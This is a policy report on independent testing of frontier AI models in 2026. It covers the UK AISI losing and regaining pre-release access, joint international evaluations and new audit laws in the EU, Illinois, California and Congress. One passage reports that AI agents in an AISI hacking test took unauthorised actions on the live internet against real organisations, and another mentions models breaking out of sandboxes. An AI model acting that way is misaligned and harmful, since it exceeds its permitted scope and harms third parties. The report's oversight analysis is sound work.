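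This was only a request, and OpenAI executives pointed out that the promised voluntary framework did not exist yet, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models two weeks earlier. OpenAI could reasonably expect that it might be treated the same way if it refused, so it is hard to call its agreement entirely voluntary.

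Administration officials met technology leaders in early August to settle a process for reviewing AI models. The process would cover only closed models, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Later reports suggested that the government's role went beyond testing. Anthropic and OpenAI each give selected partners early access to their strongest models, and CNBC's sources said the government now had to approve those partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disputed this, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

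An evaluator in this position needs permission from both the developer and the government. A developer can explain its reasons and negotiate a contract, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with METR, but there are no published rules for how an evaluator could qualify for the government's approval or appeal a refusal.

### How AISI lost access and got it back

British officials do not usually say which models AISI is testing. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The policy may have good commercial reasons, but outsiders cannot easily notice when AISI loses access. The record for the rest of the year consists of official statements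 and leaks.

| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By June | AISI has Mythos and Fable before release | Minister, on the record |
| Around the end of August | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release | Government and AISI's director, on the record |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | AISI's director, on the record |
| 24 September | News breaks that the White House wants to test new models before AISI does | Unnamed American and British officials |
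| 11 October | News breaks that the White House has dropped this request | Press report |
| 12 October | AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Minister, on the record |
| By 10 November | AISI has tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release | Press report |
| 1 December | AISI publishes a test of GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI's own publication |

In July, AISI was using versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that ordinary customers could not buy. In one test, it gave AI agents a hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of these agents ran on Mythos 5, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI itself disclosed the incident, and on 1 October it published an account of its security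 improvements.

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model whose pre-release tests excluded AISI. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also wrote that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and other companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Some British officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American developers.

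On 24 September, Politico reported a more specific explanation, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

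The request probably explains why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but nobody has confirmed this on the record. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. The American official who spoke to Politico said the policy had been to test every new frontier model in the United States first, yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. The Americans may have already finished testing that model, or they may have applied the policy inconsistently. It is also unclear what happened with Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller GPT-6 models, which came out two days before Politico's report.

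The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind after Narayan lobbied for AISI. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The best evidence came from Narayan's speech at Imperial College London the next day. He said the government had spent several weeks working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He credited conversations at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

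By saying "retain", Narayan avoided admitting that AISI had lost anything. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His speech was therefore good evidence that an understanding existed, but it left some doubt about whether the understanding covered those two companies, which mattered most.

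Events in November largely settled the question for Anthropic. AISI, alongside METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, before their release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The evidence for OpenAI is slightly less direct. AISI reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, that it tested these models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Ordinary customers can't do this, so AISI clearly had special access, but this does not prove that it had GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did.

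Neither government has published an agreement that would prevent another interruption. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but that falls well short of a promise of permanent access.

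### The American argument and the replies

The American official told Politico that the aim was to make US systems secure before partners received the models. This reasoning has some merit. In the first month of Anthropic's restricted programme, about 50 partners used an earlier Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown software flaws. Whoever has such a model first can repair their own systems before someone else uses a similar one to attack them. Each additional organisation with access also adds accounts that a thief could use, and AISI's accident in July shows that a skilled evaluator can lose control of a test. However, the official is not reported to have mentioned that accident, and American developers and their contractors had similar ones.

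But the argument supports testing in the United States first, not keeping AISI out until after a model's release. If American officials need two weeks, AISI could start in the third. Excluding AISI would also do little to prevent theft if the developers' own security is poor. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

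British officials replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone", in a statement reproduced by Mint. AISI's December results are an example of such a risk. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike its earlier simulations, this one had no deliberate way in, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts. Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

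After these results, the NCSC warned that some British companies' networks could be vulnerable. It advised organisations to take old systems offline and treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. British companies need this kind of warning as early as American ones do, because attackers can use the same models against both. If AISI had to wait until after a model's release to test it, attackers would already have the model when the warning came.

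The public also has an interest in AISI keeping its early access, which neither government has stressed. With CAISI's reports paused, AISI was the main government evaluator publishing results on named American models. If it lost early access, people in both countries would depend more on the developers' own accounts and on private evaluators such as METR, which work under the terms developers give them.

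The two governments also disagree about global rules for AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations in September that Britain could act as an "honest broker" and help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI. He plans to make this the main theme of Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. AISI therefore depends on the goodwill of an administration that opposes one of the British government's main aims in AI.

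Britain is also trying to depend less on others. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the government was putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware. The investment might eventually give Britain more bargaining power, but it is unlikely to produce a rival to the leading American models soon.

Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on 30 June, before the September request and while Mythos and Fable were still unavailable. UK AISI describes it as an agreement to work together so that the risks of advanced AI are well understood and managed. Such cooperation can give both countries better tests and more people to run them, but neither can give the other access to a model it doesn't control.

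### Testing on other countries' infrastructure

Most countries have much less bargaining power than Britain, but they can join tests led by others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published three such joint exercises. Adan and colleagues checked the public record of each to find out what every member institute had done.

| Exercise | Who led | Roles of some other members |
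|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes | Not recorded |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore led the language tests and ran them all on its own platform | Kenya labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili; Australia ran its own tests |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore and the United Kingdom | Kenya wrote new tasks; Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran tests; the United States did not take part |

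In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Some other members also ran models, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada doing so. Canada translated and labelled material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and Kenya did similar work for Kiswahili. Because Canada is a rich country, Adan and colleagues conclude that national income does not fully explain which members ran models. They can't tell whether either country wanted a larger role.

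Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise, it worked within harm categories and instructions that Singapore had put into practice, and found, for example, that models sometimes gave partial harmful instructions in Kiswahili after a disclaimer. In the third, it was one of only two non-lead institutes to contribute new tasks, but the lead institute ran Kenya's fraud and phishing tasks with its own scoring tools. Kenya was the only one of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the exercise's design but did not run models.

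The exercise used AI models as automatic graders, and they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India was not a member of the network, and Kenya, which could best have judged the Kiswahili answers, did not control the grader. An institute that ran its own tests could have compared the grader's scores with its own speakers' judgements and changed the grader before the final results, though the records do not show that a Kenyan-run test would have avoided the errors.

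Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, two of which were Kenya's parts in the joint exercises. They asked separately who designed each project and who controlled its resources.

| Design | Control of resources | Projects | Independence of the African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly or partly external | External | 4 | None or minimal in two; the other two had no Africans in design or analysis |
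| African-led | External, or no resources used | 5 | Partial in three; the other two only reviewed existing work |
| African-led | Fully or partly African-led | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

Money was not always the obstacle. Researchers in Barcelona used a single consumer graphics card for their study of foetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The African co-authors received credit for collecting the images, but not for the study's design or analysis. By contrast, the South African project SAfriSenti achieved a high degree of independence using university computers and inexpensive cloud services, without outside funding, although it relied on volunteers to label the data.

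Sunbird AI, in Uganda, was equally independent. A foundation grant paid for the processors it needed, which one of its main studies used for about 20 hours. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, relied on short-term support from five sources. None of the five projects that compared models' abilities had secured computing power for the next round, so they might be unable to repeat their tests when new models came out. None recorded any access to a commercial model before its release, so their findings could not affect the decision to release it.

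Adan and colleagues acknowledge that resources and independence are linked partly by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of being independent. But in these projects, leading the design was never enough by itself for independence.

For joint exercises, they recommend that each member get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work, with the right to publish. They also want developers and cloud companies to offer multi-year access, and governments to pay for permanent computing and staff. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, so dedicated computers and direct access might be enough for it to run its own fraud tests in Kiswahili on released models.

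Britain could let Kenya run part of the next exercise, but it could not promise Kenya access to an unreleased American model, because Britain can't be sure of getting access itself. If a model's weights are public, as Kimi K3's are, an institute with enough computing power can keep a copy and test it for as long as it likes.

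## Laws on who may audit and who must open up, 2025 to 2026

Nobody outside the company can keep a copy of a closed model, but a law can require the developer to let someone examine it. By December 2026 the EU, Illinois and California had made rules on outside evaluation, and members of Congress had proposed three competing bills. The rules differ on who approves the evaluator and by what criteria, who chooses and pays it, whether the developer must grant access, and what the public can read. Of these, only the EU's law already gave anyone the power to demand access to a model, and it gave that power to a regulator, not to evaluators such as METR.

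### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act does not require the evaluators to be from outside the company.

That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

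Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, on top of their own tests. An evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the risk, has experience testing models, keeps information secure and agrees to protect commercial secrets. The developer decides whether a candidate meets these criteria, and no official body checks. The developer also picks the evaluator and settles any payment.

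The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable earlier one. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions make sense while evaluators are scarce. But the developer makes the safety comparison itself, and a developer that offered five days of access and a strict contract might well find that no good evaluator wanted the job. The main protection against this is that the developer must justify the lack of an outside evaluation to the EU's AI Office.

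The rules entitle evaluators to "adequate" access, information and time without specifying amounts, but they are more precise on some details. A developer may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train the next model for the test. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate with legal action or account closures against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings. Longpre and colleagues had asked American developers for much the same promises in 2024.

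The AI Office receives a full report on each model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. The public may get only a summary, without the parts that would reveal trade secrets or weaken safeguards.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger rights than any private evaluator. It can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code, despite Google's lobbying in 2021. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

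The Commission can also appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers, to do the evaluation. This avoids most of the conflict of interest common in the rest of the field, because an expert who writes a harsh report doesn't need the developer to invite them back. But the experts still depend on the Commission to appoint them, and the Commission has to be willing to use its power.

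Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. It is unclear whether the AI Office had used them to gain access to a model by December 2026, and it could request access without announcing it.

### Illinois requires audits from 2028

American states began by requiring transparency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they look for and reduce catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around this approach. But someone still has to check whether developers follow the frameworks they publish.

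Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The results must be published, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

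Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Companies would probably worry more about the embarrassment of an unfavorable published audit.

Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). New York's law probably requires no audits, since Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Latham & Watkins both say it requires none. WTTW News, however, reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply.

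### California's voluntary tier of auditors

California took the opposite approach to Illinois, which requires audits but has no official list of people fit to do them. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. **Neither law requires any developer to have an audit.**

SB 813 creates a voluntary status called "independent verification organisation", or IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency will grant it to auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks. The text, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, tells the agency to consider whether an applicant:

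- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain which measurements and methods its assessment relies on
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones
- is free from the control of the company it assesses, and doesn't depend on that company for its operations or management

An IVO can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency also has to write procedures for suspending IVOs or revoking their status, for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. It must hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their advice could keep the criteria realistic, though it also gives developers a say in who qualifies to judge them.

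Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in its funding that bears on its independence. The law does not require anyone to publish the IVO's assessments.

A developer might still hire an IVO for protection in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the developer's audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the meaning of this phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A plaintiff could also use an audit against the developer if it found a fault that the developer never fixed.

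Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more legal protection. In one, certification by an approved private body would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version only presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut. Either version would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to choose the most lenient certifier. The final wording gives them much less reason to do either. Lawmakers probably made the right choice, since nobody yet knows how well these assessors can judge a model, but the scheme now has no obvious source of customers.

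The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, as the bill's source.

### California's register

The companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 unless they are registered with the Government Operations Agency. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants provide their contact details, any accreditations, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and a written procedure identifying the standards they use. The agency doesn't test their competence before listing them, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

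The rules apply mostly once an auditor is at work. Auditors have to use staff who between them have the necessary skills, and may not:

- audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence
- evaluate a system or process that they helped to design or run
- assign someone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit
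- seek, discuss or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit

These rules are stricter than AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, which mostly calls for disclosure. If they had covered METR's November 2026 assessment, the evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during it would have had to stop the talks or leave the team. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

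The auditor gives its report to the company. The report must describe faults, suggest remedies and list any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. This helps a conscientious developer, but a company can also ignore the report. If the auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register, and the law protects the auditor's employees if they report the violation.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead of those in AB 1405, if their reports cover the same subjects. The state's accountancy board, not the AI agency, investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but it leaves a large accounting firm largely exempt from the new rules that a new nonprofit evaluator must follow in full.

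The definition of a covered audit may matter more than any of these rules. A covered audit examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 would probably need to register, but a laboratory that measures how well a model can hack probably would not. Earlier drafts of SB 813 were broader. One covered audits of whether a model met minimum requirements for safety or reliability, and another, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The narrower definition covers a company's compliance systems rather than its models, so much of the work that METR, Apollo Research and AISI do may fall outside it.

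### The order that moved the dates forward

Under the original timetable, the agency had until January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and until January 2029 to open the register. On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed this up. According to Mondaq, the agency now has to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027 and open the register by either 1 May or 1 December that year (Mondaq gives both dates). The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

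The order also asked the agency and a group of national experts for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on much stronger measures. These would place IVOs on site at frontier developers, have IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, create a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models, and require developers to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model. It is unclear whether the agency delivered its advice on time. The governor can't impose most of these measures alone, because a duty on developers to admit IVOs would presumably need a new law.

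Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended the two laws by arguing that the public can't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers can still evaluate their own models instead of using an independent auditor, and the laws mainly affect the quality of independent audits. Newsom called on the federal government to set national rules.

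### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) then sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous 36 months.

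| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO of whether its framework and safeguards are good enough |

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That may be a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually come from a company below the thresholds.

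The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor needs no licence, but it must have shown competence and have experience using technical experts in frontier safety. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, if it still has one, would therefore prevent Anthropic from hiring Goodfire, but would not prevent OpenAI from doing so.

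IVOs would face a stricter test. They would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to find them independent of the whole AI industry, so a stake held by a rival of the developer they audit could also count against them. Each applicant would have to submit a plan covering its tests, its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up as models change. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only if every part of the plan was adequate.

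### How an IVO assessment would work

A very large developer would have to hire an IVO and give it prompt access to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The developer could set only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to report any serious limit on what it could see. The assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only internally. The bill doesn't define levels of access as Charnock and colleagues do, so an IVO that wanted to fine-tune a model might still have to argue that this was "reasonably necessary".

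The IVO reports at least every six months, and each report starts a timetable:

1. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same moment.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it will do about any recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

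The first step would change the balance between evaluator and developer more than anything else in the FRONTIER Act. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and no one else would have had to see it. Under the Act, the government would have the evaluator's report before the developer read it.

Under the bill, the developer could redact trade secrets and details that might endanger security, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had joined the scheme, could challenge a redaction that seemed too broad, and the Under Secretary would review it. METR had no one to appeal to when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence in November. The bill exempts the full report from freedom of information requests, so the public would have no other way to get it.

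If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), developers could contest the order at a hearing where the Secretary must justify it, and this would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on these grounds. Anthropic had no comparable protections when the export control order came in June.

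The hardest part of the IVO's job is to decide what counts as safe enough. The bill's test is whether a developer has reduced risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An evaluator might be able to estimate how much a model helps someone who wants to make a virus, but it is much less clear how the evaluator would weigh that against a benefit such as faster drug discovery. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little agreement about what the key risks are or how they might arise. Two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

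### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, it seriously departed from the plan, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make.

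This gives IVOs a reason to be strict that the Gujarat auditors lacked. It might also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to notice. Catastrophes are also rare, so waiting for one is a slow way to identify a lenient IVO. If an inadequately safeguarded model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, an IVO that kept approving it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years (0.99^10).

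The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one, which could catch lenient IVOs sooner. This is close to the unannounced rechecks in Gujarat if the government uses it regularly and sends a different IVO, but the bill doesn't require the government to do either.

The threat of losing its licence would have to be the main check on an IVO, because the bill largely removes the threat of lawsuits. After a catastrophe involving a model that a licensed IVO had assessed, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A small nonprofit would be reckless to take the job without this immunity, since one claim could be thousands of times its budget. But the immunity also means that an IVO would owe victims nothing if it had merely been careless.

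### Revisions and rival bills

The July bill would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI praised the bill's auditing provisions as strong and its limits on states as narrower than those in an earlier draft.

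On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version of the July bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The details of licensing and access may therefore have changed too.

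Two stronger proposals followed the FRONTIER Act within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

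The SAFE AI draft is the clearest on who chooses the evaluator, because the company could not choose its own. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and its evaluators would be as exposed to White House pressure as CAISI was in 2026.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to have difficulty passing AI legislation, partly because President Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back and has encouraged "self-policing". For now, the main federal pressure comes from the voluntary White House accord that leading developers signed in September. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called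 the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Too few assessors

All the laws that rely on private auditors depend on there being enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objected in June 2026 that a similar blueprint would require building up private assessors from nothing. It argued that a government team could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

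Fathom, which also supports the FRONTIER Act, said when the bill came out that it wants a competitive market of verifiers instead. Competition might improve methods, and several IVOs would be harder for one administration to control than a single agency. But the market would have only five customers. An IVO that lost one large client might lose a fifth of its possible business, so it would have a strong reason to keep that client happy.

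The bill's sponsors allowed for a shortage of IVOs. Developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence, and IVOs could bring in specialists for parts of the work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, what stops others from becoming IVOs and how independent they are. Waiting for the first licence would delay the requirement, though. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules came out at the 180-day deadline and the first IVO got its licence six months later, developers would have until mid-2029 to hire one, and might have released a dozen more models by then.

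The Institute for Security and Technology is probably right that government assessment would be quicker if Congress paid for it, since CAISI's current budget would not fund much. A government team would be more independent of the developers but less independent of the president, so it may be best to have government and non-government evaluators check each other.

### Costs of entry

Rules that keep out bad auditors can also keep out good small ones. California plans to fund its register of auditors through fees. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version. If 100 auditors registered and fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That is trivial for a large accountancy firm, but for a nonprofit it is roughly half of one employee's salary or more. The final law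 is simpler and only caps fees at the cost of running the register, so the legislature could use public money to keep them lower.

A federal licence might be harder to get. An evaluator would have to show independence from the AI industry, and it is not obvious who could. Apollo Research sells services to developers, METR gets free use of their models, and many of the best researchers used to work for developers. Few experienced evaluators would qualify if the regulations counted all of these ties, but the requirement would mean little if they counted none.

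### Different rules in different states

Technology companies complain more about the number of laws than about any one of them. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued at a December panel that differing state requirements would be especially costly for small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where the rules became too difficult. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of abolishing them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

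Schruers's point is somewhat persuasive about AI laws in general but not very persuasive about frontier audits. A company with $500 million in revenue, or one that has spent $1 billion on AI, can afford to satisfy two auditors. Duplicate audits would mainly waste evaluators' time, since the same few experts might have to write similar reports for Illinois, Washington and Brussels. SB 813 sensibly requires California's agency to accept, as far as practicable, audits that a company has already had under similar rules, if they meet the state's requirements.

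Trahan's answer is the federal floor, which would set a minimum for every state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A state law could easily be stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and courts might take years to settle the question. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has larger fines than Illinois's law and covers much smaller companies, but if the final bill is weaker, it might fall short of the minimum Illinois would set.

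### Auditors chosen by the audited

The laws address this objection least well. The developer picks its evaluator in Illinois and California, under the EU code, and for both checks in the FRONTIER Act. California's laws, and the FRONTIER Act for its yearly audit, bar a developer from paying more for a good result. But rules about the size of a fee can't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next year, as factories in Gujarat could.

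The sponsors rely on other pressures to keep auditors honest. In California, the pressure is removal from a register. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose its licence, its reports would go straight to the government, and its work could be rechecked. These measures would help a good deal, but the July bill lets developers choose their IVOs. It would help more if the Under Secretary assigned IVOs to developers, as the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would. This would not be hard to organise with only a handful of very large developers.

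| Law or bill | Who approves the evaluator | Main criteria | Who chooses and pays | Must the developer grant access? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (July 2025, voluntary) | Nobody; the developer judges | Expertise, security, confidentiality | Developer | Yes, if it signed, with exceptions | A summary, where necessary |
| EU AI Office (powers from August 2026) | Commission | Expertise, independence from developers | Commission | Yes, or face a fine | No fixed duty to publish |
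| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No official scheme | Independence | Developer | It must have an audit | Audit results |
| California SB 813 (criteria due May 2027) | State agency, voluntary | Expertise, independence | Developer, if it wants an audit | No | Yearly report about the IVO |
| California AB 1405 (compulsory from 2029) | State agency registers it | Disclosure, then conduct rules | Developer, if it wants an audit | No | Details of the auditor, not the audit |
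| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (July bill) | Nobody | Competence, no shared financial interest | Developer | Yes | Summary and redacted report |
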